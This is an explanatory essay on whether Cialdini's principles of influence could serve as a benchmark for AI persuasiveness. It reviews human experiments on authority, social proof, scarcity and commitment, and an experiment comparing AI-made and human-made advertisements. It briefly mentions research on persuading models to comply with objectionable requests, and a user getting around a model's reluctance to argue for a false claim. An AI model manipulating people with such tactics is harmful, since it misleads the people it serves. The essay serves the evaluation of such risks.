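# Cialdini's principles of influence as a test of how persuasive AI models are

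## The principles of influence and the case for testing AI models on them

The principles of influence are seven general reasons why people say yes to requests: reciprocity, liking, unity, authority, social proof, scarcity and commitment. Robert Cialdini, an American social psychologist at Arizona State University, set out six of them in his 1984 book *Influence* and added unity in 2016. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write advertisements and argue for political positions, and in several experiments they have matched or beaten human persuaders. Researchers could use Cialdini's list to test these models. They would ask a model for messages that use authority, social proof, scarcity or commitment, score the messages, check the scores against the responses of real people, and treat a high score as a warning. Whether such a test would measure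 dangerous persuasion depends on several linked assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

### How Cialdini arrived at the principles

Cialdini began by spending three years undercover among people who persuade for a living, applying for jobs and attending training at used-car dealerships, fundraising organisations and telemarketing firms. According to his university's W. P. Carey School of Business (2007), he also interviewed marketing and advertising professionals and studied the tactics of military and corporate recruiters.

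Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* why tactics used in business can show what persuades people. Salespeople whose tactics work stay in business and teach them to trainees, while those whose tactics fail drop them or go broke. The tactics that survive over time and across many trades should therefore reflect tendencies people act on. Cialdini grouped the tactics he observed under six principles, and experimental studies then tested each one.

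Watching professionals gives a good reason to study a tendency, but measuring its strength takes an experiment. A car dealer who closes a sale after trying five tactics does not learn which of them mattered, and may well teach all five.

### The seven principles

Reciprocity is the tendency to return what one has received. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) reports that the charity Disabled American Veterans got replies to 18% of its fundraising letters, and to 35% when it enclosed a few personalised address labels. Liking is the tendency to agree to requests from people one likes. At Tupperware parties, where a host sells kitchen containers to friends at home, one study found that fondness for the host influenced purchases twice as much as regard for the products. Unity is the tendency to go along with people who share one's identity, as when a graduate gives money to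 a student caller from the same college. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, on Cialdini's own website, lists unity among the universal shortcuts.

Authority is the tendency to defer to people who are, or appear to be, experts or officials. Cialdini reports that at one hospital where he consulted, hanging physiotherapists' diplomas on the wall raised patients' compliance with recommended exercises by 34%. In a 1955 experiment, three and a half times as many pedestrians followed a jaywalker into traffic when he wore a business suit as when he wore a work shirt, although the suit didn't show that he knew when it was safe to cross. Rhoads and Cialdini also describe a mock trial in which a highly qualified witness swayed jurors more than a moderately qualified one only when he testified in jargon they could hardly follow. Authority seems to matter most when people cannot judge the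 content for themselves.

Social proof, which some studies call consensus or norms, is the tendency to do what one sees others do, especially others like oneself. For example, a diner in a strange town picks the full restaurant over the empty one. When researchers collecting for a charity door to door in Columbia, South Carolina, showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given, residents were more likely to give if the list was longer. Similarity also matters. New Yorkers who found a lost wallet were highly likely to try to return it after learning that another New Yorker had tried, but learning of a foreigner's attempt made no difference.

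Scarcity is the tendency to value something more when it is rare or about to run out. Shops use it when they put "Last three days" in the window. Rhoads and Cialdini trace it to two sources. Rare things often are better, so rarity serves as a rough sign of quality. People also resent losing a freedom they had and want the threatened thing more, which psychologists call reactance. In one experiment, people who received two biscuits in a jar rated them more highly than people who received ten of the same biscuits. The highest ratings came from people who saw the experimenter take away a jar of ten and leave two, explaining that other participants had wanted so many. That last condition mixes scarcity with social proof, which makes it hard to score the two separately.

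Commitment, which Cialdini also calls consistency, is the tendency to act in line with what one has already said or done. Someone who has told all her friends that she will run a marathon finds it hard to skip training. Israeli researchers asked half the residents of an apartment complex to sign a petition for a recreation centre for people with disabilities, and nearly everyone they asked signed. Two weeks later, collectors asked all the residents for money, and 92% of those who had signed gave, compared with 53% of those who had never seen the petition. Salespeople call this technique of starting with a small request the foot in the door. Cialdini thinks commitments are strongest when they are active, public and voluntary. The principle also requires an earlier act for the person to be consistent with. A single advertisement can only appeal to commitments the reader already has, whereas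 a conversation can create new ones, so a test made of single messages suits authority or scarcity better than it suits commitment.

Cialdini wrote most of these accounts for people who wanted to use the principles, and he picked vivid cases. The cases show clearly what each principle means but are a poor guide to how large its effect usually is.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The petition study measured compliance, meaning whether residents gave money. Belief change, a shift in what people think is true or good, is a different outcome, and either can occur without the other. For example, a letter could raise compliance by half, from 20 to 30 donors in every 100, while people's average opinion of the charity stays at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

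The residents whom nobody had asked to sign served as the control group, the people who go without the treatment so that researchers can see what would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only that 92% of the signers donated would give the petition far too much credit, since about half the complex would have donated without it. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, here 92 minus 53, or 39 percentage points. (Relative to the control group, donations rose by 74%, which is a different and more impressive-sounding figure for the same result.)

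An odds ratio also compares the groups. The odds of giving are the number who gave divided by the number who did not, which is 92/8, or 11.5, among the signers and 53/47, or about 1.1, in the control group. The odds ratio is therefore about 10. In another of Cialdini's studies, researchers asked passers-by to chaperone young offenders on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. When the researchers first made a huge request and asked about the zoo trip only after it was refused, 50% agreed. The choice of measure matters here, because this effect is nearly as large as the petition's in percentage points (33 against 39) but its odds ratio is only about 5.

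In many persuasion studies, participants give a rating instead of a yes or no. Researchers often measure the effect in these studies with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If readers of a message rate a policy at 55 out of 100 on average, a control group rates it at 50 and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5/25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average reader's rating is higher than about 58% of the control group's ratings.

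The reliability of a measuring instrument is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Its validity is the degree to which its scores measure what they are supposed to measure and predict what they are meant to predict. A bathroom scale that shows 75 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 70 is reliable but not valid.

Most existing tests of AI persuasion that have been compared are reliable individually but disagree about which models are most persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. To check reliability, they split each test's items randomly into halves and compared the scores. Eight of the nine tests had a reliability between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They then compared how those eight tests ranked the models. The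 average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it was 0.00 among the five most capable models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. The eight reliable tests disagree too much to all be measuring the same trait.

### What a persuasion benchmark is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that anyone can give different models the same test and compare the results. Developers want one for persuasion to check models before release. Regulators want a standard they can hold developers to, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing. In one existing test, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models tried to shift people's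 opinions on nine controversial topics through conversation.

The main obstacle is that studies with people are slow and expensive. They also face ethical limits, since researchers may not defraud volunteers to measure how well a model commits fraud. The review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) classifies 30 automated methods that don't use human participants. Many of them use a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. Such tests can keep pace with new models, but they don't show whether people would respond the same way.

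A language model can also be the target of persuasion. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three roles for a model: persuader, persuaded party, and judge of other people's persuasion. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which Cialdini co-wrote, studies models as the persuaded party. A benchmark for dangerous persuasion instead tests the model as persuader. A model that is easy to persuade is not necessarily persuasive; for example, it may give in easily to a claim of authority but be bad at making one.

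### The argument for a test built on the principles

A principle-based test is appealing largely because many people already understand its categories. London Business School presents all seven principles to managers as reliable triggers of agreement, and Cialdini called them "easy for most people to grasp", even without formal education in psychology. A regulator or a journalist can read a message that cites nine out of ten doctors, see the appeal to authority, and object if somebody has labelled it wrongly. They would find it much harder to dispute a score that a trained model gives a whole text.

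The checking is also inexpensive, since two readers with a written guide could label a large batch of messages without deceiving voters or pressuring patients. Research on people already gives test designers evidence about which features of a message matter. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) takes about thirty pages to review compliance and conformity research, mainly from 1997 to 2002. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a study of department-store clerks in which each of the original six principles significantly increased clothing purchases when the clerks used it in their sales technique. Separate scores could also show a developer what to fix, since a model that invents expert endorsements needs a different remedy from one that invents deadlines.

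To get from such a score to a conclusion about danger, one has to accept four premises:

1. The principles reliably move people.
2. Researchers can score a model's use of the principles reproducibly.
3. People's preference for a message measures its power to persuade.
4. The score predicts dangerous influence once the model is in use.

Each of these could be true while the next is false. Scarcity might move shoppers even if two laboratories disagree about how often a given model appeals to it. The laboratories might also agree on the frequency even if the appeals change nobody's mind. Preferences are easy to collect, but they do not measure persuasion. A forced-choice preference is the share of people who pick one of two items when they must pick one. If 60 people in 100 choose one advertisement over another, the first is better liked, but all 100 might still buy nothing. Measuring a persuasive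 effect would require a control group that saw no advertisement.

Inferring that a persuasive model is dangerous is probably the hardest step in the argument. Cialdini argued that real expertise and honest deadlines help people decide well, and that only deceptive or coercive use of the principles is wrong. A count of appeals to authority would not distinguish a doctor's sound advice from a swindler's fake credentials. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) call separating beneficial from harmful influence a central challenge for any measure of how models affect people's views.

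Low scores are also hard to interpret. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, each model had to argue for a false claim to a simulated persuadee. GPT-5.6-Sol scored low because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low score reflected unwillingness to argue for the claim, and a user who found a way around that would have a very able persuader.

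### Published tests that come close

As of December 2026, no published test suite appears to give each model separate scores for authority, social proof, scarcity and commitment with people as the audience, though several studies do part of this.

Some researchers have counted how often the principles appear in what models write, though these counts do not measure any effect on readers. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found social proof in 59% of 517 responses from several families of models. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) coded 28 samples of religious guidance and found commitment and consistency in 23, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and scarcity in none. The difference in social proof suggests that such counts depend heavily on the topic and the task, though the models and the coders also differed.

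Other studies replace the human audience with a model. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) instructs models to use named strategies, including scarcity. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) scores models both as persuaders and as simulated persuadees, but does not break down the results by principle. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does label Cialdini's principles, in messages that AI agents sent to one another. The agents planned to use social proof in 84.8% of cases but used it in 49.6%, so scoring a model on its stated intentions can be misleading.

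Studies of how well AI models persuade people usually don't test Cialdini's principles. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranks models by how far they moved participants' political views. In its first study, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models with participants in Britain, the United States and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measured both propensity (how often a model uses given persuasion tactics) and efficacy (how much its messages change what people believe or do). This is close to what a regulator would need, but the paper covers harmful manipulation rather than Cialdini's principles.

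The closest experiment to the proposed test is *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose between human and AI advertisements that used authority, consensus, scarcity or rational appeal. It did not test commitment, and it did not score the models separately because one author picked each AI advertisement from the output of three models.

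## What experiments on people show about authority, social proof, scarcity and commitment

People believe the principles reliably influence behavior in large part because of a few famous experiments, most of which found large effects. Psychologists have since repeated some of them and combined many related studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the precise ones. The later estimates are usually smaller, partly because of publication bias, which is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones. A small study reaches statistical significance only if the effect it measures happens to be large, so published small studies tend to exaggerate the most.

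### Authority

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each participant acted as a teacher and was told to give a learner in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but cried out as if he did, while an experimenter told the teacher to go on. In this basic version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about one in 800 would.

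Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, each with 20 or 40 participants. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going to the maximum of 450 volts. Overall, 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. The rate ranged from 1 in 40 when participants chose the shock levels themselves to 37 in 40 when they only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks. The version with self-chosen levels, which had no orders, is the nearest thing to a control group. Compared with it, the experimenter's orders in the basic version raised the rate by 60 percentage points.

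Four of the eight features that Haslam and colleagues found to affect obedience concerned the experimenter. Participants obeyed more if he gave explicit directions, had legitimate standing, stayed in the room and was not contradicted by a second experimenter. When he left and told them to carry on alone, 9 of 40 went to the end. The pooled analysis did not find a reliable effect of the setting, though many textbooks list its prestige as a factor because only 19 of 40 obeyed when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport. That is 15 percentage points below the basic version, but rates also differed by 15 points (26 of 40 against 20 of 40) between two Yale versions that differed only in which actors played the learner and the experimenter.

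Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure with unsuspecting volunteers. Partial replications usually stop at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 participants in the standard role went to 150 volts in a Polish replication. The researchers expected participants who first taught the learner the material to obey less, and the results partly confirmed this. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports even higher obedience, with only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeying orders to give another person real shocks, and describes people who come to an experiment as extremely obedient.

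Experiments on source credibility, in which people read the same message under different names, are closer to what a language model can do than experiments with an experimenter in the room. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles but varied the supposed source. For example, some students were told that an article about atomic submarines was by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students moved towards an article's position when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument better than its source.

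Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell's 1993 meta-analysis of such experiments found that the source accounted for 9% of the variation in people's responses, and that expertise had the strongest influence. With two groups of equal size, 9% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.6, a medium effect. But the average covers only studies with statistically significant results, so it overestimates what a named expert usually adds. Authority probably does persuade people, but how much depends heavily on who is speaking and how soon afterwards researchers measure the effect.

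### Social proof

The best-known field experiments on social proof took place in hotel bathrooms. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) compared the standard request to reuse towels for the sake of the environment with a card saying that almost 75% of guests reused theirs. In a similar study, described in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, researchers placed different cards at random in the 190 rooms of a Holiday Inn in Tempe, Arizona, and trained the room attendants to record what guests did. The guests did not know that anyone was studying them.

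In the first experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 44.1% of guests who saw the social-proof card reused a towel, compared with 35.1% of those who saw the standard card. Every guest saw a card, so the 9-point difference is what social proof added to an existing appeal. In a second experiment, 49.3% reused a towel after reading that most previous guests in their room had done so, compared with 42.8% for the other social-proof cards combined and 37.2% for the standard card. Yet a separate group said that being a guest in a particular room mattered little to their identity.

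Attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) describes a study at an American holiday resort, with almost 400 observations per condition, in which a message about what other guests did worked only when the researchers added that guests approved of saving energy. In a study at alpine resorts in Austria and Switzerland, guests used fewer towels after a message about their own room than after one about hotel guests in general, but the two messages together did no better than a standard environmental appeal.

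Bohner and Schlüter then ran their own experiments in two German hotels. In the first, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests reused a towel after a social-proof message and 83.7% after the standard message. The social-proof message about guests who had stayed in the same room, the most effective version in the United States, did worse than the one about guests in general (78.0% against 85.6%). The second hotel had no towel programme, so the experiment could include guests who saw no message. Of these guests, 64.3% reused a towel, compared with 76.5% after a social-proof message and 93.3% after the standard message, although only 30 guests saw the standard message.

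German guests who saw no message were more likely to reuse towels than American guests who saw the most effective card. A claim that 75% of guests take part may impress people where reuse is uncommon but add little where most people already do it. However, Germans in a pilot survey guessed that 46% of guests reused their towels, so 75% may not have seemed low to them. Bohner and Schlüter also suggest that people who care about the environment attend more to the reason for a request than to how many others comply. Whatever the explanation, a test based on one country's responses could rank messages wrongly for another.

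Statisticians who pool the towel studies also disagree. One team combined seven of them and reported that the data were about 37 times as likely if social proof worked as if it did not. Carlsson et al. (2017) showed that this method treated all guests as participants in a single experiment, and that the evidence becomes inconclusive if the effect is allowed to differ even slightly between hotels. Carlsson et al. estimated an odds ratio of about 1.25, which would raise towel reuse from 35% to about 40%. They found no sign of publication bias in the seven studies.

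There is much more research on health messages. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies with 85,759 participants. The messages told people, for example, that seven out of ten women in their area had attended cervical screening, or told doctors that they prescribed more antibiotics than their colleagues. The average effect was d = 0.14, which fell to 0.01 after correction for publication bias.

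The correction came from robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models to the same studies. The models differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they assume selective publication. The method averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predict the data better. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 144 estimates from field studies of environmental behaviour. The effect of comparing people with others fell from 0.077 to 0.008, and the effect in towel studies, across all types of appeal, fell from 0.168 to 0.023. An earlier reanalysis, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reached a similar conclusion about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose.

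*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the Replication Index blog run by Carlsson's co-author Ulrich Schimmack, argues that the method behind these near-zero figures overcorrects. The average includes models that assume an effect of exactly zero, which can lower the estimate of a real but modest effect. A check by Hardaker and colleagues gives this objection some support. When they left out the models that treat larger effects in less precise studies as a sign of bias, the strong evidence for zero across all 144 estimates disappeared, and the data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect. For comparisons with other people, though, the estimate was still only 0.021.

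Social proof could still work in some settings even if its true average effect were zero. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that the effect still varied between studies after the correction, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If effects follow a bell curve around 0.01, about one in eight would exceed 0.2, and about one in nine would be that large in the wrong direction. In one large trial, letters comparing about 2,500 healthcare professionals with their peers had an effect of 0.34 on prescribing. In another, a social-proof message to about 4,400 veterans did not improve attendance at appointments. The largest precisely estimated effect, 0.99, came from a media campaign that ran across a whole American state for 15 months, but the evidence for a single sentence about what most people do is much weaker.

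### Scarcity

In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Worchel and two colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to biscuits from a nearly empty jar than to the same kind of biscuit from a fuller one. Cialdini points out in *Influence* that people wanted the scarce biscuits more and thought they should cost more, but did not find them any tastier.

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 131 studies and found that scarcity messages had an average effect of 0.31 on people's intention to buy. This measure is comparable to Cohen's d, so the average person who saw a scarcity message had a stronger intention to buy than about 62% of those who did not. The effect on general attitudes to the product was about half as large, at 0.15.

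Barton and colleagues reported that it would take 20,400 missing estimates of zero effect to make the result statistically insignificant, but they did not calculate an average corrected for publication bias. This is only weak reassurance, because far fewer missing studies could make the effect much smaller. Doctoral dissertations provide better evidence, because students usually finish them whatever they find. The 40 estimates from dissertations averaged 0.35, slightly more than the 0.31 in peer-reviewed articles, so selective publication by journals probably does not explain most of the effect.

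The main weakness is that the outcome was an intention to buy, which people can state without spending any money. Of the 193 estimates, 178 came from hypothetical situations, many with students as participants. The 15 estimates from actual situations averaged 0.35, with a wide 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.61.

The kind of scarcity also matters. A shop can say that a product has nearly sold out (high demand), that the maker produced only a few (limited supply), or that an offer ends tonight (a deadline). For practical products, high demand had an effect of 0.41, while limited supply and deadlines had almost no effect. For products that people buy for pleasure, limited supply had the largest effect at 0.55, followed by deadlines at 0.32 and high demand at 0.17. The average effect was 0.70 in South Korea, 0.28 in the United States and 0.05 in Germany, but the South Korean and German figures each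 come from only eight estimates, and the overall difference between countries was not quite statistically significant.

Scarcity can also put people off. In an experiment with 100 people reported in *Research on the negative effect of product scarcity appeals*, average willingness to buy environmentally friendly products was 3.34 in the control group and 2.26 in the group that saw a scarcity appeal. The drop is almost one and a half standard deviations, which is so large for a marketing message that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure. Still, a scoring rule that gives every scarcity message a positive mark would miss such results.

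### Commitment

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the foot-in-the-door technique in California in 1966. In their first experiment, a caller asked women a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later, he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the women's homes listing all the household products in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. The figure was 33% among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any.

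The second experiment ended with a request to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in the front garden. Only 17% of residents agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those asked earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed when the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, even though a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as someone who does such things, which would explain why the two requests don't have to concern the same subject.

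A Macmillan Learning article on the study objects that these percentages include people whether or not they agreed to the small request. Counting everyone avoids one bias, since people who agree to a small request may be more agreeable to begin with, and comparing only them with the control group could make the technique look too effective. But the result then shows the effect of being asked, without isolating the effect of having said yes.

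Later studies found a much weaker effect. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fifteen years of foot-in-the-door research and concluded that the effect was real but small. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the opposite direction. The more recent synthesis by Hardaker and colleagues includes ten estimates from attempts to change environmental behaviour through commitments, which are too few to settle the matter. Their average was 0.43 before correction for publication bias, the largest for any type of intervention examined. After correction it was 0.09, with a range from slightly harmful to about 0.5. The corrected estimate was 0.21 without the models that treat larger effects in less precise studies as a sign of bias.

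Theory gives some reasons why the results vary so much. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, agreeing to a first request leads to further support only if the person feels free to refuse and has no outside reason, such as a payment, to agree. The paper also describes the opposite prediction, called slacktivism, that someone who has worn a ribbon or liked a post in support of a cause will feel they have done enough and then do less.

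Cognitive-dissonance theory, one proposed explanation of commitment, holds that people who freely act against their opinions feel uncomfortable and shift their opinions to match. The classic test asks participants to write an essay that contradicts their own view, and makes only some of them feel that they had a choice. Researchers repeated this test in many laboratories and did not find that a sense of choice increased the change in attitude, a failure they discuss in *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024). The result weakens this explanation but does not affect the field evidence on small requests.

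Some classic experiments on requests have produced similar results when repeated. The zoo study, in which people refused a huge request and then accepted a smaller one, relies on reciprocity. When the requester backs down, the other person feels a duty to give way too. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe repeating the study with 410 people on a campus in Cologne, Germany, and finding almost the same pattern 45 years later.

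Because commitment depends on an earlier act, testing it takes two steps. A researcher has to make a first request of a randomly chosen group, then later make a second request of everyone and compare the two groups. A single advertisement includes no first request, and its writer doesn't know what each reader has already done. A low score for commitment in a test made of single advertisements would therefore be weak evidence about a chatbot that could ask a user to state a goal and bring it up later.

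### When people recognise the tactic

Most adults have seen many advertisements and know some of the tricks. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called this understanding persuasion knowledge. According to their model, people learn persuaders' goals and tactics over the years. When they notice a tactic, they stop treating the message as plain information and decide how to respond to someone trying to influence them. They may discount the claim, look for another seller or buy the product anyway because they want it.

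The evidence broadly supports the model. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that most studies find more resistance and less favourable opinions of marketing once people apply their persuasion knowledge, though the results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on what happens when a publisher reveals that a company paid for content. Disclosure made people more aware of the persuasion attempt and more resistant to it, and lowered both the message's credibility and their opinion of the brand. These studies concern advertising in general, so they do not show how much recognising a particular appeal, such as one to scarcity, weakens it.

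An appeal can still work on people who notice it. A shopper may understand why a shop announces that two items are left and still not want to miss them. In the scarcity studies, the effect was 0.48 when the same people saw products with and without the scarcity message, which makes the message easy to spot, and 0.31 when different people saw each version. Barton and colleagues think that people who see the message repeatedly are more likely to notice it and therefore respond more, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

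A test that counts uses of the principles can miss the subtle ones. A clumsy sentence such as "Experts agree, and stocks are running out!" is easy for raters to label and for readers to see through. A skilled writer might mention in passing that the author spent twenty years as a nurse, an appeal to authority that two raters could easily miss. If the score depends on what raters notice, a model could raise it by being less subtle.

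### Whether the four scores can be added

Cialdini made his list by sorting tactics according to why they work. To build a psychological scale, by contrast, researchers write many items, check whether people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, and drop the items that do not fit. The total score is then meaningful because the remaining items appear to measure the same ability. Sorting tactics requires no such check. A salesperson who is good at citing experts may be poor at creating urgency, and the same could be true of a language model.

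Adding scores also assumes that each principle contributes the same amount whatever else a message contains. Milgram's results contradict this. With an experimenter giving orders and no peers present, 25 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. When two other teachers, both actors, urged the participant on, 29 did. When the two others refused to continue, only 4 did, although the experimenter gave the same orders as before. Peers who urged the participant on raised the rate by 10 percentage points, while peers who refused lowered it by more than 50. Separate scores for authority and social proof would therefore not predict the outcome unless they also showed whether the two pushed in the same direction.

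Some cues belong under two principles. "Nearly sold out" means both that a product is scarce and that many other people wanted it. Barton and colleagues attribute the appeal of such products partly to people's wish to conform, and the appeal of limited editions to their wish to stand out. A test that counts "nearly sold out" under both scarcity and social proof would score the same words twice, but counting it only under scarcity would average it with "limited edition", which works for nearly the opposite reason.

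The principles cannot be weighted by their measured effects because the available figures refer to different things. The 0.31 for scarcity comes mostly from hypothetical purchases. The 0.01 for social proof comes from health behaviour such as screening and prescribing, after a correction that nobody has applied to the scarcity studies. Milgram measured obedience to a man in the same room. Much of the difference between the scarcity and social proof figures could come from what the researchers measured and how they analysed it, rather than from scarcity being far more powerful.

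Defenders of the principles can reasonably reply that a small average effect can still matter when a message reaches millions of people. Supporters of nudges often make this argument, and both Papakonstantinou and colleagues and Hardaker and colleagues acknowledge it. Hardaker and colleagues give an uncorrected average effect of 0.028 for studies with more than 500 people per group. If half of the people who receive a request would agree anyway, an effect of that size would raise agreement by about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 110,000 additional people among ten million recipients. The researchers' objection that even simple interventions can be costly has less force for a language model, which can write another message for very little money.

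The argument from scale holds only if the effect is real, and small effects are much harder to test for. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a study needs at least 40,100 observations to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, or about 20,000 in each of two groups. A test of five models on four principles would have twenty treatment groups and one control group, so it would need about 420,000 people to detect effects that small in every treatment group.

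## The advertising experiment that compared AI and human use of the principles

The experiment closest to the proposed test had 800 participants rather than 420,000. That was enough because the researchers asked people which of two advertisements they preferred and did not try to detect whether an advertisement had changed anyone's mind. Meguellati and colleagues, most of them at the University of Queensland in Australia, published it in December 2025 together with a smaller study of personality. Both studies used advertisements for an invented phone called the Xphone.

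In the personality study, 400 people in the United States saw a one-line slogan for the phone, written either by a person or by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each slogan was aimed at people high in openness (an appetite for new ideas) or high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry), and all appeared with the same picture. The human slogans came from Winter, Maslowska and Vos (2021), *The effects of trait-based personalization in social media advertising*, which found only limited benefits from matching advertisements to personality. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness slogan an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from other participants. Matching brought no gain for neuroticism. When participants then picked a favourite from all four slogans, they split almost evenly: 51.1% chose one by GPT-3.5 and 48.9% chose one by a person.

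### How the experiment on the principles worked

For the larger study, Meguellati and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 200 people to each of four appeals: authority (experts endorse the phone), social proof (many people use it), scarcity (the offer will not last) and "cognition" (the phone has sensible features). Each participant saw two advertisements side by side, one made by AI and one made by people. Both used the assigned appeal, and each had its own picture and text.

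Participants picked the advertisement they preferred. They then explained the choice in their own words, described what had influenced it, and guessed which advertisement AI had made. The researchers did not mention AI's part in the advertisements until that last question. The task took about two minutes.

The researchers collected text for the AI advertisements from three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4. The pictures came from Midjourney, an image generator. One author, a computer scientist with no training in advertising, then chose the version of each appeal that they thought looked best. The paper doesn't identify which model wrote the chosen texts or how many versions the author considered.

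Meguellati and colleagues also don't identify who made the human advertisements, referring in one passage to "human experts" and in another to "the average human creator". This matters because beating an advertising agency would be far more impressive than beating a colleague who spent an hour on the task.

Meguellati and colleagues cite a review by Cialdini and Goldstein as the source of their four appeals, but one of these, cognition, is not among Cialdini's six principles. His list does include consistency, which he also calls commitment. The "cognition" label may come from Winter and colleagues, who measured their participants' need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In the advertisements, it meant an appeal to reason. This appeal is a useful comparison because an advertisement that doesn't rely on experts, crowds or deadlines is roughly a list of the phone's features.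 But the experiment did not test commitment, so it covers only three of the four principles in the proposed test.

### What people chose

Overall, 473 of the 800 participants (59.1%) preferred the AI advertisement. The table gives the results for each appeal. The paper does not report the values of Cohen's h, an effect size for proportions, but they can be calculated from its counts.

| Appeal | Chose the AI advertisement | Published effect size (d) | Cohen's h against an even split | Correctly guessed which one AI made |
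|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% (126 of 200) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 62.5% |
| Social proof | 62.5% (125 of 200) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75.5% |
| "Cognition" | 59.5% (119 of 200) | 0.38 | 0.19 | 64.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% (103 of 200) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 31.0% |

The AI advertisement's lead was statistically significant for authority, social proof and cognition, but not for scarcity. Men and women chose the AI advertisement about equally often, and it received between 56.6% and 63.2% of the choices in every age group.

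Meguellati and colleagues attribute the lead to more polished writing and a better match between picture and text. Participants called the AI advertisements "professional" 44 times and "inspiring" 36 times, and 32% of the written comments praised their colours or how well the image suited the words. People who preferred the human advertisements tended to mention authenticity and clarity. The researchers connect these comments to the theories that people absorbed in a story are more open to its message and that people trust information more when it is easy to take in. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure absorption or ease of reading.

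They explain the scarcity result using Friestad and Wright's idea of persuasion knowledge, arguing that a phrase such as "Act now!" alerts readers to a sales tactic, and that the quality of the advertisement no longer matters once readers are on their guard. This does not quite follow, because both advertisements in the pair used scarcity and every participant had to choose one, so a person who distrusts deadlines could still prefer the better picture.

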